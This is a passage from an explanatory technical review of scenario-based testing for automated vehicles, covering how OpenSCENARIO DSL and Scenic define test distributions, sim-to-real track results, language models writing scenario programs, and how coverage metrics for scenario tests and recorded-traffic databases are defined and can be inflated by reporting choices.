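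The second strategy produced much more varied runs, especially from loosely constrained descriptions such as car-following. But some of its 350 attempts produced runs that did not satisfy the description, and others ran out of time, most often for the difficult overtake. Its attempts also took longer.

The results are good evidence that the pipeline works for a few vehicles on a simple road. They are weaker evidence that it is useful for testing, partly because the similarity measure ignores speed. Two overtakes along the same path, one at 50 km/h and one at 100 km/h, would score 1. The same automaton is also used to set the plan's goals and to judge the trace, so the monitor could miss a mistake in translating the text. Bartocci and colleagues also looked at the runs to guard against this.

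One run on a three-lane road revealed a problem in the description itself. Car v1 started behind v2 in the middle lane, moved left and got ahead. Then v2 moved into the left lane behind it. The run satisfied every constraint because the two cars were in the same lane with v1 in front, even though v1 had never moved back. The scenario's author had assumed that v2 would stay in the middle lane but hadn't written that down.

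Bartocci and colleagues suggest requiring v2 to be in a particular lane at the start and at the end. That excludes this run but still lets v2 leave the lane and return in between. ASAM's "keep_lane()" would prevent that, but only if the author thinks to include it. Someone writing each concrete scenario by hand would probably never produce such a run, so generating scenarios has the useful side effect of exposing the author's unstated assumptions.

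RoadLogic's evaluation also avoids the problem of a car under test that doesn't follow the planned scenario, because FrenetiX drives every vehicle towards its waypoints. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (Rong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this problem by replanning during the simulation. A language model translates an English description into constraints, and the solver Z3 finds movements for the other vehicles. The program then reruns Z3 with the latest state of the car under test, so the other vehicles can adjust to what it has done. On 80 descriptions, this method produced the intended scenario more often than a system trained on driving data.

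### Which runs the tool chooses

An abstract scenario defines a set of runs, and a test suite contains only some of them. The ASAM standard deliberately leaves the selection to the tool because users want different things, such as a single run, a representative variety of runs, or a quick way to reach a coverage goal. A tool conforms as long as every run it produces satisfies the scenario description.

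This freedom can change a test result. Suppose v2, the car under test, brakes too late if v1 moves back only 5 metres ahead of it but copes well with any larger gap. The description allows gaps of 5 to 10 metres, and for simplicity the tools use whole metres.

| How the tool chooses the final gap | Runs with a 5-metre gap | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the six values equally often | 17% | 83% |
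| Only the two ends of the range, equally often | 50% | 50% |
| The largest value every time | 0% | 100% |

All three tools follow the same specification correctly and test the same car. They differ only in the test distribution, which is not part of the specification. ASAM warns that the more abstract a scenario is, the less certain it is that another user will derive the same set of concrete scenarios.

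A tool can choose tests "at random" in several ways, which can produce different mixes of tests. Suppose a one_of has two branches, braking and changing lane, and a tool can find 10 different braking runs and 90 different lane changes. If the tool first chooses a branch with equal probability, about half of the tests will involve braking, but if it gives all 100 runs the same chance, only about a tenth will.

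Version 2.2.0 has no built-in function for distributing the values of a parameter, but authors can add probabilities by calling external code. ASAM's *Annex C* shows how to do this, for example to make 30 per cent of the vehicles cars, 30 per cent lorries and 40 per cent motorcycles, or to draw speeds from a normal distribution. Part of the test distribution is then defined in a separate program, so a reader with only the scenario file cannot reconstruct the full distribution.

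Even when values are drawn with the right probabilities, the finished tests may not follow those probabilities. RoadLogic's second strategy drew its values at random, but some attempts failed or ran out of time. If short starting distances make planning harder, for instance, attempts that use them will fail more often, and short distances will be rarer among the finished tests than among the values drawn.

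An outsider with the description and the recorded traces can check that every run is an instance of the scenario. To check how often each kind of run occurs, they need the complete list of runs, including the discarded ones, but the description gives no expected frequencies to compare against. The scenario language Scenic solves this second problem by including probabilities in the description.

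## Scenarios as probability distributions: the Scenic language

Scenic is a probabilistic programming language. Each program contains random values and defines a probability distribution over the results it can produce. The first paper, *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2019), introduced the language for static scenes, which give the position, direction and other properties of every object at one moment. The extended version, *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2022), added behaviour over time. A Scenic program defines which scenes can occur and how often each kind occurs, whereas an OpenSCENARIO DSL description defines only which runs satisfy it.

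### A parked car in ten lines

This program combines examples from the 2022 paper, in the current syntax. A parked car pulls into the road as the car under test approaches. (A complete file would also name a map.)

```
model scenic.domains.driving.model
behavior PullOut():
    gap = Range(10, 20)
    while (distance from self to ego) > gap:
        wait
    do FollowLaneBehavior()
ego = new Car with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()
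spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
parked = new Car left of spot by 0.5, with behavior PullOut()
require (distance to parked) > 25
```

The first line loads a library that defines cars, lanes and common driving behaviours. The "ego" line creates the car under test. It gives no position, so the library's default places the car at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. An omission in Scenic therefore has a definite meaning, whereas OpenSCENARIO DSL leaves the choice to each tool.

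The next line picks a random point on the stretch of curb visible from the ego car, and the parked car stands half a metre to the left of that point. Scenic calls phrases such as "left of spot by 0.5" specifiers. With them, the author doesn't have to calculate the position of the car's centre, which depends on the car's width. The width depends on the model of car, which may itself be random. Scenic works out the order in which to draw these values.

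The behaviour "PullOut" picks a random distance between 10 and 20 metres when the run starts. The parked car waits until the ego car is that close and then drives off along its lane. The "require" line keeps the two cars more than 25 metres apart at the start, so the parked car never pulls out immediately. Scenic adds some requirements of its own, such as that objects must not overlap.

Scenic draws the value of a random variable once per scene. If an author writes `speed = Range(30, 50)` and gives `speed` to two cars, the cars will have equal speeds in every scene. To draw the second speed separately, the author has to write `resample(speed)`.

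The program produces a starting scene and a policy, a rule for choosing each party's next action from what has happened so far. The simulator then computes the resulting movement, so the same program can lead to different runs in another simulator or with another car under test.

### What a requirement does to the frequencies

Let P(x) be the probability of scene x when Scenic ignores the "require" statements, and let A be the set of scenes that satisfy them. The full program then gives each scene in A the probability

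P(x | A) = P(x) / P(A),

and gives every other scene the probability zero. For example, "x = Range(0, 1)" followed by "require x > 0.5" makes x uniform between 0.5 and 1.

To sample from this distribution, the tool uses rejection sampling, which Scenic's *Scene Generation*, a page of the official documentation, describes in these steps:

1. Draw a value for every random expression in the program.
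2. Check the built-in requirements and the author's own.
3. If any of them fails, discard the whole scene and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, keep the scene.

If a condition is true in 2 per cent of draws, the tool needs 1 / 0.02 = 50 draws on average for each scene it keeps. There is a 36 per cent chance that the first 50 draws all fail, and it takes 149 draws to be 95 per cent sure of a success. If the requirements contradict each other, only the tool's default limit on the number of attempts stops the search. A solver such as Z3 can often prove that requirements are contradictory, but if a sampler finds nothing, the condition could be either impossible or very rare.

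Sampling a starting scene is usually fast. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred draws, which took a few seconds. Scenic also avoids some draws that are certain to fail. For instance, if a car must fit entirely on the road, its centre can't be right at the edge, so Scenic excludes those positions in advance. This can cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more without changing the distribution.

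Requirements about the course of a run take longer to enforce, because the tool has to simulate the run before it can reject it. If a condition is true in 2 per cent of runs and each simulation takes 20 seconds, each accepted run would take about 17 minutes on average. Discarding runs can also hide faults, as with the overtake in OpenSCENARIO DSL. For example, "require eventually ego in intersection" removes any run in which a fault stopped the car under test before the intersection.

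A requirement also changes the frequency of everything correlated with it. Suppose a program puts the ego car on a city street in 20 per cent of draws and on a motorway in 80 per cent, and requires a pedestrian within 10 metres.

| | City street | Motorway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Share with a pedestrian within 10 m | 9% | 0.25% | 2% |
| Accepted scenes | 180 | 20 | 200 |
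| Share of accepted scenes | 90% | 10% | 100% |

City streets make up 20 per cent of the draws but 90 per cent of the accepted scenes. If cars drive at 40 km/h in the city and 110 km/h on the motorway, the average speed falls from 96 to 47 km/h, even though the requirement doesn't include speed. The car's colour is independent of roads and pedestrians, so its frequencies stay the same.

If the 20 per cent estimates how much of its time the car spends in cities, then 90 per cent is the right share for the moments when a pedestrian is close. If the author wanted a fifth of the tests to take place in a city, the mix is wrong, and the author would have to write one program for each type of road and decide how many scenes to take from each. Taking 800 motorway scenes would require about 320,000 draws. In either case, the 90 per cent is not written in the program, but an outsider can recover it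 by running the program and counting the city scenes.

Scenic also supports soft requirements. "require[0.9]" means that a condition must hold with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Before drawing each scene, the tool decides once whether to enforce the condition, with a 90 per cent chance that it will. If the condition would otherwise be true in 2 per cent of draws, it holds in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 90.2 per cent of scenes. If the tool decided again after every rejection, each retry would give it another chance to accept a scene without the condition, and the condition would hold in only 17 per cent of scenes.

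### The author's numbers

Scenic makes the author's probabilities explicit, but they may still be inaccurate. In a 2022 experiment, Fremont and colleagues tested a simple driving program in the CARLA simulator. The car under test turned right at a junction as its light turned green, while a crossing car ran the red light. The distance between the two cars when the light changed was drawn uniformly from 10 to 30 metres, and the crossing car's speed was drawn uniformly from 5 to 12 metres per second. The cars came within 5 metres of each other in about 21 per cent of 2,000 runs in one simulated town and about 17 per cent of 2,000 runs in another.

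Most of these failures happened when the light changed at a distance of 15 to 25 metres. If all of them had, writing "Range(15, 25)" instead of "Range(10, 30)" would have raised the failure rate for the first town from 21 to about 42 per cent, with the same car and simulator. The failure rate therefore depends on the assumed distances at which lights change, as well as on the car.

Authors can base their distributions on data, and in the image experiments described below, the default colours of cars follow statistics about real cars. Their default positions are simply uniform over the road. Nothing in the syntax distinguishes a measured distribution from a convenient one, so a reader needs a separate record of where each number came from. (Fitting the frequencies of a whole domain is a larger task, which needs data on use.)

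Some Scenic programs don't have a fixed distribution. Scenic can leave the choice of certain values to VerifAI, a companion tool that searches for failures and can use the results of earlier runs to choose the next values. This finds faults efficiently, but the resulting failure rate depends on how well the search worked.

### Unrealistic on purpose: the car-detection experiments

The earliest experiments with Scenic, from 2019, used its control over frequencies to test and train SqueezeDet, a now-old neural network that detects cars in images. Fremont and colleagues rendered the scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and measured precision (the share of the network's detections that are correct) and recall (the share of the cars that it detects). They reported the experiments again in 2022, and the figures here come from that paper.

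The network was first trained on 4,000 images of one to four cars in all kinds of weather and at all hours. Its precision was 83.1 per cent on general test images, 85.7 per cent on sunny noons and 72.8 per cent on rainy midnights, while recall stayed between 92.6 and 94.3 per cent. On rainy midnights, then, the network found about the same share of cars but made more false detections. The general test results did not show this weakness, partly because rain was less common than sunshine in the default weather.

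The second experiment started with 5,000 images that other researchers had collected by letting the game's own drivers roam. It replaced 250 of these, or 5 per cent, with images from a six-line Scenic program in which one car partly hides another. The results are averages over eight training runs.

| Training images | Precision, original test set | Precision, overlapping cars |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 62.8 ± 6.1 |
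| 5% replaced | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |

Precision on overlapping cars rose by six points, and performance on the original test set did not drop. The variation between training runs was about as large as the gain, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The third experiment began with an image of one car that the network mistook for three. Fremont and colleagues wrote variants of the scene, each changing some features and keeping the rest fixed, and generated 150 images from each. Precision was 80.3 per cent when they varied the model and colour of the car. It was only 50.5 per cent when they varied the background alone, which suggested that the background was not the cause. Further variants pointed to cars close to the camera. Replacing a tenth of the original training images with scenes of close cars raised precision on general images from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent,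 while recall fell from 92.7 to 91.6 per cent. The usual remedy of cropping, flipping and blurring the misread image lowered precision to 78.7 per cent.

None of these gains required realistic frequencies. The experimenters chose to make the added images of overlapping cars 5 per cent of the training set, and a test set made up entirely of rainy midnights is useful because it differs from real traffic.

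### From the simulator to the test track

A simulated failure may also be an artefact of the simulator. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated runs of one Scenic program with real runs at GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. In the program, a self-driving car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. Three values had uniform distributions: the delay before the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

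About 2 per cent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team picked seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe ones, and two clearly safe. A real car running the open-source driving software Apollo was then tested 23 times with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
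| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended in a collision. These results are good evidence that simulation can find cases worth trying on a track, because random choice from a set in which 2 per cent of cases are unsafe would rarely have found an unsafe one. They are much weaker evidence about rates. With eight runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 62.5 per cent unsafe rate would stretch from about 24 to 91 per cent, even if the runs were independent.

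The 93.3 per cent is also less reassuring than it sounds. If both percentages held for all 1,294 cases, about 8 per cent of runs on the track would be unsafe, four times the simulated rate, and most of those failures would come from cases that were safe in simulation. The true unsafe rate is probably lower, because the team had chosen 10 of the 15 "safe" cases for being close to failure, and the one that proved unsafe on the track was among those 10.

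Results also varied widely between runs of the same case. In five track runs of one case, the smallest distance between car and pedestrian ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose on the track because a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Some came from the driving software, since five simulations of a single case also differed even though the simulator was deterministic. The team attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to poor planning, in which the car switched between yielding and overtaking. It attributed another to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path, and the collision to a failure to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

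### Searching recordings for a scenario

Track tests are slow. At GoMentum, eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a faster check, which searches existing recordings of real traffic for scenes that match the Scenic program and tests the perception system on those. The recordings need labels that give at least the type, position and direction of each object. A label matches if the program could have produced it, meaning its probability (or probability density) under the program is greater than zero. The method turns the program and the label into formulas, and a solver checks whether they are consistent.

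That version handled single moments. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to behaviour over time. In its example, a car follows its lane and changes lane when it comes within a certain distance of a stationary car, with that distance drawn at random between 1 and 15 metres. At 12 metres, the car might change lane or continue, depending on the draw, so a recording of either matches. A lane change at 40 metres doesn't match, because no draw could have produced it. The recording may also contain unrelated objects, such as a pedestrian who isn't part of the manoeuvre. The method was more accurate than commercial vision-language models on the same searches, and orders of magnitude faster. An empty result means that the data set has no example of the scenario.

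These searches use the program's probabilities only to separate possible scenes from impossible ones. A gap of 10 metres matches equally well whether the program produces such gaps in half of all scenes or in one in a million. A normal distribution gives every value a nonzero density, so if the program describes a gap as "Normal(20, 1)", a gap of 60 metres counts as a match. "Range(17, 23)" would produce mostly similar scenes but exclude the 60-metre gap.

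### ScenicRules

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used Scenic to build *ScenicRules*, a benchmark for automated driving that combines 19 driving rules, ranked by priority, with 200 programs for common situations and 27 for near-accidents. To choose the common situations, they listed the feasible combinations of manoeuvres and relative positions for an ego car and two other vehicles, then picked 100 with a pedestrian and 100 without. Each of the 3,232 combinations with a pedestrian differs from at least one of the chosen 100 in at most two attributes. This spreads the tests widely over the possible situations but does not account for how often each occurs in traffic.

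They tested two simple drivers, one that followed fixed rules and one that had learned by trial and error. Each broken rule adds 2ᵐ to a penalty, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Chang and colleagues then scale the total so that 0 means that the driver broke no rule and 1 means that it broke every rule. The average penalties on the programs without pedestrians or cyclists were:

| Programs | Rule-based driver | Learned driver |
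|---|---|---|
| Common situations | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Near-accidents | 0.470 | 0.252 |

The rule-based driver is slightly better than the learned driver in common situations and much worse in near-accidents. In a combined test set, the learned driver would score higher overall if near-accidents made up more than about 3 per cent of the runs. The ranking therefore depends on how common near-accidents are, which the benchmark doesn't estimate.

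Across the benchmark, the drivers broke at least one rule in 77 to 99 per cent of runs. The rules include keeping enough distance from other vehicles and staying in lane, and a search method chose the values in each run to find violations, so these figures are not accident rates.

### Programs written by language models

Chang and colleagues based their near-accident programs on collision reports from California. They gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash a one-paragraph summary of each report, and it wrote a program in about 30 seconds. A person typically had to make only minor corrections. Language models have been much less reliable without such corrections.

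Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *David vs. Goliath*, gave models 30 descriptions in English and had 11 researchers rate the simulations that resulted from five of the models. GPT-4o scored highest of the five, with 52.8 out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Together, the five models earned 67 per cent of the possible points on easy descriptions and 24 per cent on hard ones.

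A program that runs may still describe the wrong scene. GPT-4o produced 20 working simulations from the 30 descriptions. A much smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced 21, but it often left out important elements or added things that nobody had requested. Bauerfeind and colleagues point out that even a file containing only comments passes the syntax check.

In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) used 123 harder descriptions, many from crash data and United Nations vehicle regulations. When they simply asked Gemini 3 Flash to write each program, none ran. They then had it write each program piece by piece, with syntax instructions, reasoning steps and similar examples to imitate, and 94 of the 123 (76 per cent) ran in the simulator. With the same model, two earlier methods produced programs that ran for 30 and 16 per cent of the descriptions.

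A human evaluator compared the working scenarios with their descriptions, layer by layer, and gave them an average score of 76 per cent. The models usually got the road right (91 per cent) but had more trouble with the vehicles, people and other objects on it (58 per cent), which are often what the test is about. Gao and colleagues multiply the share of programs that ran by the average score to get an overall accuracy of 58 per cent. The share of programs that were entirely correct could be much lower. Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies and probably do better.

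Neither study checked whether the probabilities were right. An English description such as "a pedestrian crosses a multi-lane road" gives no distribution for the pedestrian's speed or starting point, so the language model has to supply one, and a video of a single run can't show what that distribution is. A program can therefore get the top score for fidelity even though nobody has checked its test distribution.

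## Coverage: how much of the stated domain has been tested

Coverage is the fraction of a chosen list of conditions, or combinations of conditions, that has been tested, and the list has to be finite. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, adopt two requirements from earlier work on testing robots: a coverage measure should give a percentage, and 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven is unsuitable because it has no upper limit, as is the number of faults found, because nobody knows how many faults there are. Counting concrete scenarios doesn't work either, because their number is virtually unlimited. For example, a cut-in at 45 km/h and one at 45.1 km/h are different concrete scenarios. Engineers therefore have to group conditions before counting them.

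Programmers also use "coverage" for the share of a program's lines, branches or paths that the tests have run. This can differ widely from coverage of the domain. A function that calculates braking distance from speed may have no branches, so a single test on a dry road runs every line without testing wet roads at all. Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, because almost every image is processed by the same lines of code. Some researchers instead count the neurons that the tests activate above a chosen threshold, but images from sunny days might activate most neurons even if none of them show fog.

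Tests can reach every condition in the domain without ever running the code that handles a broken sensor. Domain coverage is still more useful to outsiders than code coverage, because they can calculate it from test records without seeing the code.

### The cover directive

In OpenSCENARIO DSL, the "cover" directive specifies the list within the scenario. *Coverage*, the relevant chapter of ASAM's standard, gives the example of a car that should travel at 10 to 130 km/h. Steps of 10 km/h divide this range into 12 intervals, called buckets. The lines below apply the idea to a cut-in and add two more attributes, the side the other vehicle comes from and its type (one of five). They assume the scenario already has fields with these names.

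```
extend cut_in:
    event cut is @change_lane.start
    cover(ego_speed, unit: kph, range: [10..130], every: 10, event: cut)
    cover(side, event: cut)
    cover(kind, event: cut)
    cover(mix, items: [ego_speed, side, kind], event: cut, target: 50)
```

The "event" argument sets when the tool reads the value. If the ego car is travelling at 90 km/h when the lorry starts to change lane and has braked to 40 by the end, the choice of event determines which bucket the run counts towards. The default is the end of the scenario. Foretellix's *Behavior monitoring*, part of the manual for a commercial tool, warns that this event never occurs if the scenario fails, so the tool collects no data from the run. Users who want failed runs in the coverage figures have to choose another event.

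The "items" argument crosses the three attributes, which creates a cell for each of the 12 × 2 × 5 = 120 combinations. The "target" is the number of times the tests must reach a cell before it counts as complete. With a target of 50 and one sample per run, completing every cell takes at least 120 × 50 = 6,000 runs. This minimum assumes that no run lands in a cell that is already complete. If a tool chose cells at random with equal probability, it would need about 644 runs on average just to reach every cell once.

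Two further arguments deal with unwanted values. "Ignore" leaves a value out of the count, and "illegal" marks a value that indicates a malfunction of the car under test, such as driving backwards on a motorway. Otherwise, a cell counts as covered no matter how well the car drove. A separate directive, "record", stores measures of performance such as the time to collision.

The edges of buckets also need precise definitions. ASAM describes the first bucket as 10 to 19 km/h, which leaves it unclear where 19.5 km/h belongs. In Foretellix's tool, a bucket includes its lower limit but not its upper one. By that rule, 19.5 km/h falls in the first bucket, and a car travelling at exactly 130 km/h falls in none of the 12.

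### Raising the score without a new test

Suppose engineers have tested the cut-in at five speeds: 15, 35, 55, 75 and 95 km/h. They can describe the same tests in several ways.

| Coverage definition | Buckets | Reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 10 km/h | 12 | 5 | 42% |
| Steps of 10 km/h, ignore 110 and above | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Steps of 20 km/h | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Steps of 20 km/h, ignore 110 and above | 5 | 5 | 100% |

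Wide buckets are reasonable if the car behaves much the same throughout each one, but the score is not evidence that it does. The "ignore" clause is correct if the car's operational design domain ends at 110 km/h, but misleading if the domain extends to 130. A reader can check this if both the clause and the description of the domain are available.

An "ignore" condition may be hard to find. ASAM's "override" option lets users add one, or change the step, from another file, so that they can reuse a scenario library without editing it. Someone who reads only the library will then see a different list of buckets from the one the tool used. Foretellix's tool doesn't display ignored buckets at all.

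Foretellix's *Analyzing metrics* tells users to either adjust the tests to fill an empty bucket or remove the bucket from the definitions. Removing it makes sense if no run could reach it, but the score rises just as much if the bucket was only hard to reach. Users can also change the targets after the tests have finished, without rerunning them.

Coverage for the same line of code can be measured against different numbers of buckets. If the code gives no range for a speed, ASAM's default for large numerical types is five buckets (minimum, low, medium, high and maximum), while Foretellix's tool creates one bucket for all possible values. A run that fills one bucket would therefore score 20 per cent under ASAM's rule and 100 per cent in the tool.

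The standard does not specify how to calculate the overall grade either. Version 2.1.0 gives the example of an attribute with five values, three of which the tests have reached, for a score of 60 per cent, but states that the calculation is not part of the specification. Version 2.2.0 keeps the directive. Its grammar, in ASAM's *Language structure and syntax*, defines how to write a coverage declaration but gives no formula for a grade.

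Foretellix offers three formulas, which give 50, 50 and 54.55 per cent in its own small example, but the differences can be much larger. Suppose engineers have made 510 runs of the cut-in and set a target of 50 for every bucket. Both sides have reached the target. Three of the 12 speed buckets have 50 hits each, and the other nine have 40.

| Formula | Calculation | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two attributes' scores | (2/2 + 3/12) / 2 | 62.5% |
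| Share of buckets that have reached the target | 5 / 14 | 36% |
| Share of the required hits, ignoring any surplus | 610 / 700 | 87% |

To recompute a coverage figure, an outsider needs the formula, the targets and every override, as well as the values sampled in each run.

### Covering pairs instead of everything

Crossing attributes soon produces more cells than anyone can test. Ten attributes with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number by requiring only that the tests include every combination of values for any small group of attributes. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the corresponding measure, which engineers often call t-way coverage:

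t-way coverage = (combinations of t values that appear in at least one test) / (all allowed combinations of t values).

For t = 2, the ten attributes form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720 combinations. Each test fixes all ten attributes, so it covers 45 of these combinations. Covering all 720 therefore takes at least 16 tests, and in practice a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough. With randomly chosen tests, it takes 102 before the expected number of uncovered combinations falls below one.

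A covering array of strength t is a set of tests that covers every allowed combination of t values. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that six tests can cover every pair of settings for ten on-off switches, whereas testing every full combination would take 1,024.

Forbidden combinations make the smallest set of tests harder to find. If the domain excludes rain on motorways, that pair should not count in the denominator, and no test may contain it. For on-off switches without such exclusions, a simple formula gives the smallest number of tests. According to Serra and colleagues, finding the minimum becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means that no known method is sure to find it efficiently in large cases. Engineers usually accept a slightly larger set from a faster, approximate method. That set can still be small, as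 in an example from Qin and colleagues where nine tests cover every allowed pair in a computer system with 34 allowed configurations.

Pairwise tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined. For example, a car might overlook pedestrians only when it is night, the road is wet and the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes.

| Test | Light | Road | Clothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
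| 1 | Day | Dry | Bright | Pass |
| 2 | Day | Wet | Dark | Pass |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Dark | Pass |
| 4 | Night | Wet | Bright | Pass |

These four tests include all 12 pairs of values, so pairwise coverage is 100 per cent, and the car passes every test. The tests include only four of the eight possible triples, so three-way coverage is 50 per cent, and the dangerous triple is not one of those tested.

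The problem is worse with more attributes. Ten attributes with four values each have 120 × 64 = 7,680 triples, and each test covers 120 of them. A set of 30 tests that covers all the pairs can therefore cover at most 3,600 triples, or 47 per cent. Covering all the triples would take at least 64 tests.

How much this matters depends on how many conditions real failures need. Qin and colleagues summarise earlier studies of fault reports from software projects:

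| Conditions needed to trigger the fault | Share of faults, by study |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29–82% |
| 2 | 6–47% |
| 3 | 2–19% |
| 4 | 1–7% |

Faults that needed more than four conditions were rarer still. These figures are a good reason to test pairs first, but they come from conventional software with discrete settings. In a car that relies on neural networks and meets continuously varying traffic, a larger share of failures may well need several conditions together.

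Qin and colleagues also tested whether sets of tests with higher coverage find more faults. Across 295,624 sets for eight open-source projects, t-way coverage was a valid predictor of how well a set detected faults. Measures of how evenly the tests were spread generally needed less computation. The result supports using t-way coverage to choose between sets of tests, which is a more modest use than declaring a system safe once coverage reaches 100 per cent.

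All these percentages also depend on the choice of attributes and values. If nobody lists clothing as an attribute in the pedestrian example, the first and last tests cover both values of light and both values of road, and two more tests cover the remaining pairs of values. The score then reaches 100 per cent even if the pedestrian wears the same clothes in every test.

### Measuring a collection of recorded scenarios

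Many developers take their test scenarios from recordings of real traffic, so they need to know whether the recordings contain enough. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish whether the collected scenarios cover the relevant aspects of the operational design domain from whether they cover the relevant events in the recordings. Events can be missing if the people or programs extracting the scenarios overlook them.

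Their measure for the domain uses categories of scenario, such as "cut-in", and tags, such as "lorry" or "vehicle ahead in the left lane". Let N(L, C) be the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L, and let n be the number that the engineers want for each combination. Then

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories),

where the sum runs over all combinations of tag and category. The minimum prevents a surplus in one combination from making up for a shortage in another. If n is 10, a combination with 30,000 examples contributes no more than one with 10.

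De Gelder and colleagues applied this to HighD, a collection of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. With 18 tags there were 180 combinations. Each had at least 10 examples, so coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10. Calculated from their counts, coverage was 96.6 per cent for n = 100. The rarest combination, with 12 examples, was an ego vehicle changing lane in front of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moved to the right.

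The tags describe the types, positions, relative speeds and movements of nearby vehicles. None describes the weather or the light, so the 100 per cent figure does not measure coverage of rain or darkness. De Gelder and colleagues recommend deriving the tags from the description of the domain, for which ISO has published a standard list. They also point out that some combinations, such as cut-ins on single-lane roads, are hardly worth looking for.

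Coverage of the recordings is measured as the share of all moments that belong to at least one extracted scenario, which was about 75 per cent. In the remaining quarter, the ego vehicle had no other vehicle near it, or none that fitted any of the ten categories. Adding an eleventh category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100 per cent without any new recordings.

That may be a sensible addition, but adding a category as broad as "driving on a motorway" would also raise the score while providing almost no information. A program that detects scenarios where there are none would raise it too.

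A stricter measure counts other road users, giving the share of relevant vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. A vehicle can be relevant if, for instance, it comes within a certain distance of the ego vehicle. Coverage was complete for vehicles up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane. It fell substantially when the area included neighbouring lanes, because vehicles there play a main part in only a few of the manoeuvres in the scenario categories, such as overtaking. Vehicles two lanes away never played one. A further version also checks whether a vehicle is part of a scenario while it is close, since it might otherwise count because of something it did much farther away.

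### Sorting drives with a tree

The categories in such a collection are separate labels. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, by Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, instead arranges features in a tree, so a program can calculate how many kinds of scenario are possible and list those missing from the recordings.

The program cuts each drive into segments, for example one for each stretch of road on the map. For each segment, it starts at the root of the tree and follows every branch whose condition is true of the segment. The conditions are formulas in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing change over time. For example, a segment belongs to the "junction" branch if the car spends at least 80 per cent of it on road that the map marks as a junction, and a lane change occurs if the car's lane at some later moment differs from its lane now. The features the program collects along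 the way form the segment's scenario class.

The tree also states which features exclude each other. The smallest tree in the study has three types of road:

- at a junction, the car follows its lane, turns left or turns right (3 classes);
- on a road with a single lane, there is a stop sign, a yield sign, a red light or none of these (4 classes);
- on a road with several lanes, the car changes lane or stays in it, with or without a red light (2 × 2 = 4 classes).

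That makes 11 classes, and coverage is the share of them that occur in the recordings. The tree forbids a segment from having both a stop sign and a yield sign, so if a segment appears to have both, either the tree or the data must contain a mistake.

Schallau and colleagues tried several trees on 100 simulated drives of five minutes each in CARLA, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians at a time. They analysed each drive from the viewpoint of every vehicle in it, which produced 113,767 segments and 1,104 hours of driving.

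| Features in the tree | Possible classes | Observed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, manoeuvre, signs and red lights | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| The same, with other road users and traffic density | 360 | 175 | 48.6% |
| The same, with weather and time of day as well | 5,040 | 1,338 | 26.5% |

All three rows use the same recordings. Distinguishing seven kinds of weather and two times of day multiplies the number of classes by 14 and reduces coverage by almost half. A developer could report only the first row without saying anything false.

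The largest tree left 3,702 classes unobserved, too many to read through, so the program also looks for pairs of features that never occur together. It found only five. Two of them, a yield sign with medium traffic and a yield sign with high traffic, were missing because the maps contained only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road. More drives on the same maps would probably have added little, but a new map could fill many of the missing classes at once.

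Some of the missing classes may be impossible. The tree excludes only the combinations that its author ruled out, and Schallau and colleagues consider it infeasible to work out which of the others could happen. If some can't, even unlimited testing would not reach 100 per cent coverage. The classification itself may also contain errors, because they had no labelled data and checked it by watching videos of the simulated drives. They also used the simulator's perfect knowledge of where everything was, which a car's sensors can't provide.

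In the 360-class tree, 15 classes contained 85,120 of the 113,767 segments, or about three-quarters. The three most common classes had about 11,000 segments each, but one segment from each would have added just as much to the coverage score.

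## Representativeness: attaching frequencies to a domain

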